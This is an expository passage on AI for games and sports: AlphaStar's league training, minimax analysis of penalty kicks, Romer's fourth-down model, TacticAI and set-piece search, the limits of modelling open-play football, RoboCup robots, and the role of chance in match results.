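A 2026 version of the paper reports results in three other games. In Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces per player, Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar version. The same methods set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu. Sampling hidden information therefore works well in games other than Stratego, at least those that a computer can simulate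 quickly and accurately.

### StarCraft II: acting at the same time

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies that can include hundreds of units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building.

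StarCraft II advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, and both players can give orders throughout without taking turns. Even if the whole map were visible, the game would still have hidden information, as rock-paper-scissors does, because neither player knows what the other is about to do.

StarCraft II also offers an enormous number of choices. In the version played by DeepMind's program AlphaStar, each order specifies an action, the units that will carry it out, where they will do so, and when the program will next look at the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that there are about 10^26 possible orders at each step. Two orders in a row can be chosen in about 10^52 ways, which is more than the number of legal positions in chess. A game lasts around ten minutes and includes thousands of orders.

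AlphaStar did not search through these possibilities. Its network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It would have been unlikely to discover some strategies by experimenting at random. Building aircraft, for example, helps only after a long series of correct orders, and a program that tries it clumsily does worse than one that sticks to ground units. In a smaller test, AlphaStar reached a rating of 149 when trained without human games and 1,540 when it made full use of them.

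### A league of opponents

After imitation, AlphaStar learned by playing against other versions of itself. As in matching pennies, strategies can beat each other in a circle, so a program that trains only against its latest version may lose its ability to beat earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives the program's win rate against the earlier version it beat least often, averaged over training.

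| Training opponents | Rating | Against the hardest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, with harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder earlier versions | 1,540 | 71% |

To favour difficult opponents, the team gave each one a weight of (1 − x)^k, where x is the learner's chance of beating it and k is a positive number. With k = 2 and three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner would play 71% of its games against the hardest opponent and 1% against the easiest.

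The full system, called a league, also included opponents trained to find weaknesses. The three "main agents", one for each race, would eventually play people. Three "main exploiters" trained to beat the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" trained to find strategies that would beat the whole collection, including saved earlier versions. An exploiter did not have to play well against any other opponents. The main agents then had to learn to beat the strategies it found.

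AlphaStar learned to block the gap in a wall of buildings with a single unit, probably because exploiters would otherwise have slipped through. Oriol Vinyals especially credited the exploiters in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. In the team's tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The final training run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

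### Limits on speed and view

A computer can give orders much faster than a person, so an unrestricted program might win through speed alone. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 different actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and it waited 370 milliseconds on average between looks at the game. It also had to move a camera around the map, as people do, to see enemy units in full detail.

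The program kept some advantages, such as selecting any group of units anywhere on the map. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, considered the conditions fair. In one experiment, training without the limit on actions lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392, perhaps because the program refined small manoeuvres instead of learning new strategies.

An earlier version with fewer restrictions had beaten two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. In 2019 the restricted program played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and was rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Roughly 60 players were still rated above its Protoss version, and roughly 200 above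 its Zerg version.

Garisto (2019) quoted Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, as saying that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and that StarCraft was "nowhere near being 'solved'". Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their anonymous games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

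### Real-time games since AlphaStar

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the test. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source program trained in a similar league, but the program could not get an official rating without access to Battle.net. It played highly ranked people instead. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone in StarCraft II, and notes that research concentrates on two-player matches although the game allows up to twelve players.

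A simpler real-time game gave a clearer result in 2026. In Generals.io, players spread their armies across a partly hidden grid and try to capture the opponent's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned from wins and losses in self-play, without an AlphaStar-style league. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test. Real-time play and hidden information therefore don't by themselves make a game too hard for a fairly small research team, though StarCraft II also has far more kinds of unit and order.

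### What winning a match cannot prove

Nobody has proved the value of Stratego or StarCraft II, so neither game has even an ultra-weak solution. Nobody can calculate how far these programs are from perfect play, either. In limit hold'em, a computer could find the best reply to a finished strategy by going through every information set. In Stratego, even estimating the best reply is computationally intractable, according to Perolat and colleagues. A proof shows that DeepNash's learning method reaches an equilibrium, but it assumes exact calculations, so it does not show how close the trained network came to one.

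A program trained as an attacker can show that a strategy loses at least a certain amount, as the attacks on KataGo did. AlphaStar's exploiters did this during training, but they could miss weaknesses. Niemeijer's 120 games against versions of Ataraxos, 20 of Stratego and 100 of Barrage, are encouraging because he had good reasons to look for a weakness and still lost every series. Ataraxos's code is public, so other researchers can now train attackers against it, though even if they all failed, that would not prove it has no weakness.

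## Penalty kicks, fourth downs and corners: the parts of team sports that can be calculated

Some parts of team sports are small enough to calculate, even though nobody can search a whole match. A penalty kick involves two players with a few options each. A coach in American football often chooses between kicking the ball away and trying to keep it. A corner kick starts with a still ball and all 22 players in known places. The rules of chess and poker fix the result of every finished game, but researchers in sport have to estimate from past matches how often each choice succeeds. If those estimates are wrong, even an exact calculation can lead to bad decisions.

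### A penalty kick as a two-by-two game

In a football penalty, one player shoots from 11 metres and only the goalkeeper can stop the ball. It reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so a goalkeeper who waits to see its direction is usually too late. The two players in effect choose at the same moment, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The minimax theorem therefore applies, as it does to two-player poker.

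In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Kickers find it easier to shoot to their natural side, which from the kicker's point of view is the left for a right-footed player and the right for a left-footed player. The table shows how often the kicker scored, counting shots to the centre as shots to the natural side.

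| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

Let g be the probability that the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side. The kicker's chances of scoring, in per cent, are then

weaker side: 58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 94.97 − 36.67g

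natural side: 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g) = 69.92 + 22.99g.

If one of these chances were higher, the kicker could always shoot to that side. The goalkeeper does best by making them equal, which gives g = 25.05/59.66, or 42.0%. The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives the kicker's best strategy. If the kicker shoots to the weaker side with probability k, the chance of a goal is 92.91 − 34.61k when the goalkeeper dives there and 69.92 + 25.05k when the goalkeeper dives the other way. These are equal when k = 22.99/59.66, or 38.5%. The game value is a 79.6% chance of a goal.

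A kicker who always used the natural side would score 69.9% of the time against a goalkeeper who knew it. Choosing sides by tossing a fair coin would also be a mistake, because the goalkeeper could always dive to the kicker's weaker side and hold the scoring rate to 75.6%.

### Do professionals play the equilibrium?

Palacios-Huerta studied the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. On average, they played very close to the calculated strategies.

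| Choice of the kicker's weaker side | Calculated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kickers | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Goalkeepers | 42.0% | 42.3% |

According to the table of scoring rates, a goalkeeper who knew the kickers' average could reduce their chance of scoring by only half a percentage point.

If some players favour one side too much and others the opposite side, their errors can cancel out in an average, so Palacios-Huerta tested each player separately. At equilibrium, a kicker should score equally often on both sides, since otherwise the kicker would benefit from using the better side more. The two rates differed significantly, at the 5% level, for three of the 42 players, and chance alone would produce about two such results.

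Players also have to be unpredictable from one penalty to the next. A kicker who strictly alternated would use both sides equally often, but any goalkeeper could guess the next shot. The test for this counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same choice. The sequence left, right, right, left has three. Too many runs mean a player switches too often, and too few mean the player switches too rarely.

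Only two of the 42 players failed this test at the 5% level, again about as many as chance would produce. One was Newcastle's Alan Shearer, who switched sides too often. His 31 penalties formed 21 runs, when the same choices in random order would average about 15. The other, the goalkeeper Peruzzi, switched too rarely, with 14 runs instead of about 21. As a group, the players did surprisingly well, because people in laboratory experiments usually switch too often, and an earlier study found that tennis players do the same when serving.

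The tests could still have missed moderate errors. In Palacios-Huerta's simulations, the joint test of all the kickers had a 70% chance of detecting goalkeepers who chose sides by tossing a coin.

Later studies mostly reached the same conclusions. *Game Plan* (2020), by Karl Tuyls and colleagues, repeated the analysis with 12,399 penalties and confirmed several of the results. In a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021), Palacios-Huerta found that Diego Maradona's career penalties also fitted the theory.

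### What the penalty table leaves out

The agreement depends partly on allowing only two choices, left and right. In another set of penalties, Sentana Lledo, at the University of Essex, found equal scoring rates with those two options but not when the analysis allowed more. The players' choices still passed the test for randomness.

Shots to the centre may be one reason. They made up 7.5% of the penalties in Palacios-Huerta's data and went in about 87% of the time, compared with about 80% for the rest. If that difference is real, kickers should aim there more often, until goalkeepers respond by staying put. But there were only about 106 such shots, so the difference could be luck. Palacios-Huerta also ran a test with the centre as a third option, on kickers who had used it at least three times, and found no significant departure from equilibrium.

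The four numbers in the table are also uncertain. Both players chose the weaker side in at most about 230 of the penalties, so the 58.3% could easily be six points too high or too low. If the true figure were 52.3%, the kicker should choose the weaker side 35% of the time, and if it were 64.3%, he should do so 43% of the time. The observed 40% is therefore compatible with perfect play, but we can't tell from these data whether 38.5% is exactly right.

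A single table also does not suit every player. *Stop Guessing* (2025) reports that when Tuyls and colleagues grouped players by style, the recommended strategies differed between groups. The table ignores the height of the shot, although several studies recommend aiming high. Pressure also matters. Kickers scored only 73% of penalties in the last ten minutes of a match, mainly because more shots missed the goal.

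### Fourth down: a match reduced to 101 situations

In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more, and if it fails, the opponent takes over at that spot. On fourth down, teams therefore often kick. A punt gives the opponent the ball farther down the field, and a field goal scores three points. The team can also "go for it", using its last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards. Taking the ball over the opponent's goal line is a touchdown, worth almost exactly seven points on average, including the extra kick that follows.

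In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2006) calculated when teams in the National Football League (NFL) should go for it on fourth down. His model reduces a match to 101 situations: a first down on each of 99 yard lines, and two kinds of kick-off. The value of a situation is the average number of points by which the team with the ball will outscore an equally good opponent from then on.

These values depend on each other. A first down at midfield is worth the points scored before the next situation, plus the value of that situation if the team still has the ball, or minus its value if the opponent has it. Dynamic programming means calculating a situation's value from the values of the situations that can follow it. Backward induction is one form of it, but it needs a final situation to start from, and here there is none because play can keep returning to the same yard line. One solution is to set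 all the values to zero, recalculate each from the others, and repeat until they stop changing. Romer used a statistical method that gives the same answer.

The data came from 11,112 situations in the first quarters of 732 games. Romer used first quarters because the score and the time remaining, which the model leaves out, matter little that early.

Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. After any score, the opponent receives a kick-off, which is worth 0.6 points to them.

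| Result | Points scored | Value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field goal | 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Touchdown | 7 | −0.6 | 6.4 |
| Failed attempt at a touchdown | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

A failed attempt is still worth 1.5 points because the opponent has to start two yards from its own goal line. A successful one is worth 6.4 points. The attempt succeeds about 45% of the time, so going for it is worth 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5, or about 3.7 points. A field goal from this distance is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points. Going for it would be better as long as it worked more than about 18% of the time, and Romer estimated that it raises the chance of winning the match by about three percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this decision nine times and kicked every time.

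Going for it was the better choice on 1,068 fourth downs across the whole field, according to the model, but teams kicked on 959 of them. Better decisions throughout the game would bring a team slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

Romer's model treats the defence as a fixed set of probabilities, whereas the penalty calculation lets the opponent choose a strategy. Aaron Schatz, who edited the website Football Outsiders, told Scientific American that defences would play very differently against a team that went for it more often. Romer had also estimated the chances of success mostly from third downs, because teams so rarely went for it on fourth. When he checked the model against 1,338 real fourth-down attempts, the results were almost exactly what it predicted. Teams have since gone for it more often and their success rate has not fallen, which is fairly good evidence against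 Schatz's objection.

### How certain is the advice?

Analysts now usually estimate the chance of winning instead of expected points, so that they can account for the score and the time remaining. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) argue in *Analytics, have some humility* that these estimates are much less certain than they look. Their data contained 229,635 first downs but only 4,101 games with a winner. All the plays in a game share one result, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent plays.

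The researchers measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They made 101 datasets by drawing games at random from the real ones, allowing repeats. They then fitted a complete model to each dataset and counted how many models gave the same recommendation.

In a 2023 match against the Indianapolis Colts, the New England Patriots were four points behind in the third quarter, 17 yards from the goal line, and needed three yards. The model estimated a 48% chance of gaining them. The Patriots' chance of winning would be 49.9% if they succeeded and 32.5% if they failed, which averages 40.8%, compared with 39.7% if they attempted a field goal. But 44% of the alternative models rated the field goal higher, and the 90% interval for the benefit of going for it ran from −4 to +5 percentage points. A well-known public model had rated going for it a "strong" decision, with a benefit of 3.6 percentage points.

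Brill and colleagues counted a recommendation as confident if at least 83% of the models agreed, and as uncertain if fewer than 67% did. Recommendations were confident for 48% of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 and uncertain for 27%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because bootstrapping measures the effect of limited data but not of mistakes shared by all the models. For example, none of them accounted for which play a team was planning.

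Romer's main conclusion, that coaches are generally too cautious, holds despite this criticism. In cases with confident recommendations, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. The evidence for this general conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for many individual recommendations.

### TacticAI: rearranging the players at a corner

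A corner kick has many more possibilities than a penalty or a fourth down. The attacking team kicks the ball from a corner of the pitch, usually towards a crowd of players in front of the goal. Corners are worth analysing because teams rehearse them and score many goals from them. Estimates of their share of all Premier League goals in the 2025–26 season range from 16% to 18%.

Google DeepMind and Liverpool FC developed TacticAI, a program that analyses corner kicks. In *TacticAI*, Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023) trained and tested it on 7,176 Premier League corners. For each corner, the program receives every player's location, velocity, height and weight at the moment of the kick. Its input does not include the players' identities or where the ball will go.

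TacticAI uses a graph neural network, which treats the players as points linked to one another and repeatedly updates its description of each player using information about the others. It first predicts who will touch the ball first. The right player was among its top three guesses in 78% of test corners. It then estimates the chance of a shot by adding up the possibilities:

P(shot) = sum over all players of P(player touches first) × P(shot if that player touches first).

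Suppose one attacker has a 30% chance of touching the ball first and would produce a shot from half of those touches, while another has a 20% chance and would produce a shot from a quarter of them. If no other player's first touch would lead to a shot, the total chance of a shot is (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 20%.

To suggest changes, a separate network learns to reproduce the locations and velocities of players in real corners, given whether a shot followed. A coach can then take a corner that led to a shot, change the label to "no shot", and have the network generate new locations and velocities for the defenders while the attackers stay as they were. In 100 such cases, the average shot probability fell from 75% to 69%. When the program rearranged attackers instead, the average rose from 18% to 31%. These probabilities are estimates from TacticAI's own shot predictor,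 not results from corners played in matches.

Three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant at Liverpool also judged the program. In a blind test with 50 corners, they had trouble telling real arrangements from generated ones. They then compared 50 suggestions with the original corners and rated each as better, worse or not clearly different. The majority favoured the suggestion in 45 cases, which is the source of the often repeated 90% figure. In this comparison, the experts knew which arrangement was the program's. The result shows that the suggestions made sense to professionals, but not that they would produce or prevent goals.

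Liverpool's results do not settle the question either. The Irish Times' *Computer-generated corners?* (2026) reports that the club was no better than mid-table at set pieces, which include corners and free kicks, in the season it won the title. The club dismissed its set-piece coach halfway through the next season, after scoring three goals from set pieces and conceding 12. But Liverpool had said at the start that it was exploring the technology and had not committed to using it on match days. Nobody outside the club knows whether its coaches followed TacticAI's advice.

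Google announced in June 2026 that it was bringing TacticAI to the Brazilian club Palmeiras (Google, 2026). The new version also covers open play, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s TacticAI can predict football plays 8 seconds before they happen*.

### Searching for a better corner

TacticAI's suggestions resemble corners that teams have already played, because its network learned to reproduce them. *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (Groom, Groom and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff at Nottingham Forest, describes a program trained instead to look for the arrangement with the highest predicted chance of a shot. The program adjusts the attackers one at a time, by up to two metres in each direction, and can also change how they are running. When it was tested on 645 corners not used in training, the predicted chance that an attacker would touch the ball first and shoot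 rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The program often sent attackers away from their markers and then back into the empty space at speed.

The defenders in this calculation never react. The program also learned to get high scores from the same model that scored its final arrangements, so some of the improvement may come from the model's errors. Suppose ten corner deliveries are all equally good, each with a 3% chance of a goal, but a model's estimates are typically off by one percentage point. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 4.5%. A search that picks the delivery with the highest estimate will seem to have found a much better one, when it has only picked the one whose chance the model overestimated most.

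*Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces* (Kang, 2026) examined 249 corners and free kicks from 30 Italian league matches. For each one, a program tried about 180 deliveries and simulated the flight of the ball, the movements of all 22 players and the first touch. It measured the results in expected goals, the estimated probability that a chance leads to a goal. The apparent gain was 0.014 expected goals per delivery when the same model chose and evaluated the delivery, but 0.004 when a separately trained model evaluated it.

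Kang then used the average of five models to search for deliveries and another five to judge them. The best delivery was worth 0.0085 expected goals more than the real one, a 28% improvement, or about 1.4 goals per team per season. This is more convincing than a score from the model that guided the search, but the corners were still simulated. When Kang trained the whole system again, the recommended target typically shifted by 2.7 metres, so a coach could use it to choose an area but not an exact spot. The simulation also stops counting three seconds after the first touch and ignores the risk of a counter-attack, which matters because the recommended arrangements move an extra attacker forward.

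Kang's simulated defenders respond to where the attackers stand, but only in ways that real defenders have responded before. Opponents who noticed a new routine could prepare for it, which might change the best delivery. The calculation could account for this only if both teams chose their strategies, as in the penalty game, but with 22 players instead of two.

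## Football in open play: continuous movement, partial views and no exact model

A corner starts from a still ball, but in open play (the football between stoppages) the ball and all 22 players keep moving, and the rules do not divide the action into turns. Anyone who wants to search open play like chess must first define what counts as a position and a move.

### Writing a match down as a game tree

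A player's location and velocity on the pitch take two numbers each. The ball also moves vertically, so its location and velocity take three each. Describing the 22 players and the ball at one moment therefore takes 22 × 4 + 6 = 94 numbers. If each number is rounded to one of ten values, there are 10^94 positions, far more than in chess (about 5 × 10^44) and far fewer than in Go (about 2 × 10^170).

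If each player can stand still or run in one of eight directions, the 22 players have 9^22, or about 10^21, joint moves. If they choose ten times a second, they choose 54,000 times in 90 minutes, and the tree has about 10^1,130,000 end points, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10^120 for chess.

Both teams choose at the same moment, so this tree does not alternate between them as a chess tree does. A two-by-two table was enough to handle the simultaneous choices in a penalty, but a single step of open play would need a table with about 31 billion rows and as many columns, one for each combination of moves by a team's eleven players.

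These totals depend heavily on the grid and the time step, because football has no natural grid like a chessboard's 64 squares. With ten levels, a pitch of 105 × 68 metres has cells of 10.5 × 6.8 metres. Two opponents in the same cell could be fighting for the ball or standing ten metres apart, and a program could not determine whether an attacker was offside. A hundred levels would shrink the cells to about a metre and raise the number of positions to 10^188, which is more than Go has. Choosing 25 times a second instead of ten would raise the number of end points to about 10^2,830,000.

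Rounding matters in football because nearby positions can lead to different results. A pass aimed one degree off target is half a metre wide after 30 metres, and a defender may reach it instead of a team-mate. Chess does not have this problem, because it makes no difference where a piece stands within its square.

The 94 numbers also don't describe a complete position, which has to include everything that affects what can happen next. They leave out the score, the time remaining, the spin on the ball and how tired each player is. Google Research Football, a simulator used to train programs, has a compact description with 115 numbers. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, this description also covers who has the ball, which player is active and the mode of play.

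In real matches, analysts have to measure where the players are and how fast they move. *Vector field theory in motion* (2026) used data from a camera system in Spain's top division that records the players' locations 25 times a second, with a typical error of 9 centimetres. Speeds are harder to measure because analysts calculate them from changes in location. If the errors in two successive frames were independent, the calculated speed would typically be wrong by about 3 metres per second. Comparing frames a second apart would reduce the error to 0.13 metres per second, but a player can turn around in that time. *The Effective Gravitational Field of the Ball in Association Football* (2026) used public tracking files that give the ball's position on the pitch but not its height.

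### What players cannot see

Players see less of the game than the cameras record. A defender facing their own goal cannot see an attacker running behind them, and nobody can watch all 21 other players at once. Even a player who knew where everyone was would not know where the others intended to run or how much energy they had left.

We could in principle group football situations into information sets, as in poker, but nobody has a list of what a footballer might be planning. A poker program, by contrast, can list the 1,225 hands its opponent might hold, and a Stratego program can at least generate complete arrangements of the hidden pieces.

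How researchers score forecasts of player movement gives some idea of how much is hidden. A program takes a player's recent path and predicts the next part. The average displacement error is the distance between the predicted and real locations, averaged over the forecast, and the final displacement error is the distance at the end. *SRA* (2026) follows the standard practice of generating 20 forecasts and counting only the best one.

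Scoring only the best of 20 forecasts makes errors look much smaller than they would be in use. Suppose a player is equally likely to end up anywhere along a 20-metre line. A single forecast in the middle would be wrong by 5 metres on average. The closest of 20 evenly spaced forecasts would be wrong by only 25 centimetres on average, although the program knows nothing more about the player. The score is a reasonable test of whether a program covers the plausible movements, but a coach or a search program has to plan before finding out which forecast was closest.

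### Eleven people with different information

In two-player poker, a single player holds everything their side knows, whereas a football team's knowledge is divided among eleven players who see different things and have little time to talk.

In an offside trap, defenders step forward together to leave an attacker behind them. If four defenders must react to a cue, such as an opponent looking up to pass, and each independently notices it 90% of the time, all four step forward in only 0.9^4, or about 66%, of cases. In nearly all the others, at least one defender stays back and keeps the attacker onside. If a single mind controlled all four and noticed the cue equally often, the trap would work 90% of the time.

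Teams practise to reduce such failures, but the calculation still has to account for them. A team's best plan depends on what each player will notice as well as where everyone is. Theorems show that private information within a team can make planning much harder.

### Tackles and bounces

A game can have an exact solution even when what happens next is uncertain. Nobody knows the next card in Texas hold'em, but the rules make every unseen card equally likely, so a program can calculate with the probabilities. Hold'em therefore has an exact model, meaning that its rules determine the result of each move or the probability of each possible result.

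Football has no exact model. Its laws define a foul and a goal but do not specify where the ball goes when two players kick it at the same time. That depends on the angle of each boot, the timing of the contact and the state of the grass, none of which is among the 94 numbers.

The alternative is to estimate probabilities from past matches, as researchers did for penalties and fourth downs. This is difficult in open play because, as *Goal-line oracles* points out, football situations rarely repeat exactly, whereas a baseball pitcher always throws from the same distance. A Premier League season of 380 matches produces about 51 million frames of tracking data at 25 frames a second, but even the coarse grid has 10^94 positions, so practically every frame is unique.

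Goals provide some evidence of how often players do not control what happens in play. *Chance and goal scoring in association football* (Lyons, 2018) gives figures for the 1,931 goals scored in the Bundesliga and the Premier League in 2011–12. The most common sign of chance was a defender's involvement, in 22.5% of goals. A rebound came before 9.5% of them, the ball hit the post or bar in 5.2%, and a deflection changed its path in 4.8%.

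A larger study, *The influence of randomness on goals in football decreases over time*, checked 7,263 Premier League goals from 2012–13 to 2018–19 for six such signs. Chance influenced about half of them, according to German Sport University Cologne's *Quantifying the role of chance in professional football* (2021). Both counts cover only goals and leave out equally random rebounds that fall to a defender, so they cannot give the probability that a bounce favours one side.

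### Estimating the value of a position

Chess engines stop searching long before checkmate and estimate which side has the better position. Football analysts have a similar tool, the possession-value model, which estimates how likely the team with the ball is to score soon and how likely it is to concede. To value a pass, the model in *Revisiting Expected Possession Value in Football* (2025) combines the chance that the pass succeeds with estimates of what will happen in the next 15 seconds if it succeeds and if it fails.

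The table compares two made-up passes. Each value is the chance of scoring minus the chance of conceding, in percentage points.

| Pass | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pass sideways | 90% | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.44 |
| Pass behind the defence | 40% | +4.0 | −1.5 | +0.70 |

The second pass is better on average, even though it usually fails.

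Researchers measure a model's calibration error by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the event happened. For the value of successful passes, the 2025 model had an average error of 0.16 percentage points on one set of matches and 0.60 on another. Even small errors matter because goals within 15 seconds are rare. In the made-up example, an error of 0.3 points would be enough to reverse the choice between the passes. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a model can tell good passes from bad ones, because a model that gave every pass the league average would be perfectly calibrated but no use to a coach.

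*A framework for the fine-grained evaluation of the instantaneous expected value* (2020) describes an earlier possession-value model that was well calibrated and processed tracking data 89 times as fast as the data arrived, so speed is not the obstacle.

Pitch-control models estimate only which team would reach the ball first at each point on the pitch. The nearest player does not always arrive first, because a player farther away may already be running. A defender 8 metres from a point who starts from a standstill and accelerates at 5 metres per second squared needs about 1.8 seconds to reach it. An attacker 12 metres away who is already running towards it at 8 metres per second needs 1.5 seconds.

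Models of this kind need accurate tracking. *Graph-to-Grid (G2G)* (2026) tested a model that predicts where a player will pass, adding random errors of about a metre to each coordinate and corresponding errors to the velocities. The probability the model gave to the pass the player chose typically fell to a fifth of its previous value. With an older design that divides the pitch into a grid, it fell only to about a third. The loss should be much smaller with the 9-centimetre camera error reported for Spain.

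A possession value also differs from a game value because it reflects what ordinary professionals did next in broadly similar situations, rather than what would happen under perfect play. Possession values would change if a team used the model to choose its passes and opponents adapted.

### Football in a simulator

A simulator removes one of these obstacles. Its code determines the result of every tackle and bounce, so a program can play as many matches as its computers allow and learn from the results. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a three-dimensional simulator for this purpose, with three difficulty levels for full matches and a set of simpler exercises. One program can control a whole team, or separate programs can each control a player.

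The full game remained difficult. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers had done little work on five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches because training was so complex. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) attributes this difficulty to the length of a match and the number of possible team strategies, which grows exponentially with the number of players. The researchers believed theirs was the first multi-agent learning program to handle the full eleven-a-side game.

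In Google Research Football, passing and shooting are ready-made actions. In 2022, DeepMind took on a harder problem by training simulated humanoids to control their own joints. The humanoids learned to run, turn and kick before playing two against two. In 2024, DeepMind showed that small physical robots could play one against one using skills learned in simulation.

A strategy that succeeds in a simulator may fail outside it, because it may depend on how the code handles collisions. Similarly, Stratego searches that were free to depart from their network exploited the network's quirks. Real robots provide a stricter test because physics, not code, determines how they fall.

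### Robots on a real pitch

RoboCup, an annual robotics competition that began in 1997, aims to field a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050. The robots play without human control, so each one has to find the ball, keep its balance and coordinate with its team-mates.

Tsinghua University's team Hephaestus won RoboCup's competition for adult-sized humanoids in Brazil in 2025, the first Chinese team to do so (Global Times, 2025). It kept the title in Incheon, South Korea, in July 2026, beating a team from China Agricultural University 6–2 in the final, the news agency Xinhua reported (刘 and 魏, 2026). The field grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026, according to UT Austin (2026), which competed in both years. One reason is that teams no longer need to build their own robots. Xinhua counted 38 teams across RoboCup using machines from the Chinese company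 Booster Robotics, up from five in 2025.

Shared hardware makes it easier to see what software contributes. In the middle size category, all 16 teams used the same type of robot and movements trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* reports that many teams took these movements from the manufacturer, while the German team B-Human developed its own for running, shooting and standing up. B-Human won all eight of its games, scoring 9.2 goals per game and conceding 0.4. DFKI, a German research centre that runs the team with the University of Bremen, considers B-Human's own movements a decisive advantage.

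After the tournament, B-Human beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 in what RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the first eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots. It lasted one half. According to Electronics For You's *RoboCup advances autonomous robot football*, the 95-centimetre-tall robots played on a pitch larger than their usual one but smaller than a normal football pitch. DFKI credits the win partly to B-Human's passing, so teamwork already matters at this level.

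These results compare robots with other robots. In June 2025, the headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament* compared the skill of the players at a tournament in Beijing to that of children aged five or six. Cheng Hao, the head of Booster Robotics, told reporters there that robots might play against people, perhaps in a match where winning didn't matter, once the robots were completely safe (Taipei Times, 2025). RoboCup champions have already played against humans. RobotShop's *Watch World Champion Soccer Robots Take on Humans at RoboCup* comments that humans "may not be doomed at soccer quite yet" and links to an IEEE Spectrum article about one such game.

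### How much of a result is chance?

A very good team can lose to a much weaker one because football has so few goals. Suppose one team averages 1.8 goals a match and its opponent 1.1, and goals arrive at random at those rates. The better team wins about 54% of the time, draws 23% and loses 23%. If both teams scored ten times as often, it would win almost 90% of the time.

Heuer (2020), in *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast*, estimated the share of chance from twelve seasons of the Bundesliga. The method relies on the fact that luck averages out over many matches, while differences in strength do not. After removing home advantage, Heuer took each team's average goal difference over n matches and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely these averages are spread across the league. The results closely followed the formula

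variance = 0.34 + 3.05/n.

As n grows, the second term disappears, so 0.34 is the variance due to lasting differences between teams. The total variance for a single match is 3.39. Each match involves two teams, so strength accounts for 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 of this, or 20%. Including changes in form that last a few weeks raises the share to 23%.

Even someone who knew every team's average strength exactly would typically be wrong by about five points when predicting a team's points total over half a season. *Why is soccer so popular* (2024) cites earlier research that compared football with other sports and found it the most random.

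The remaining 77% to 80% includes everything that a team's strength and recent form do not predict, such as a clever tactical change or a defender's bad decision, so not all of it is luck in the ordinary sense. Some of it might become skill if a team could calculate better moves. The share also depends on the league. Home advantage is the only predictable part of the goal difference between two equally strong teams, while a match between a very strong team and a very weak one is more predictable than average.

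### How forecasts of the 2026 World Cup did

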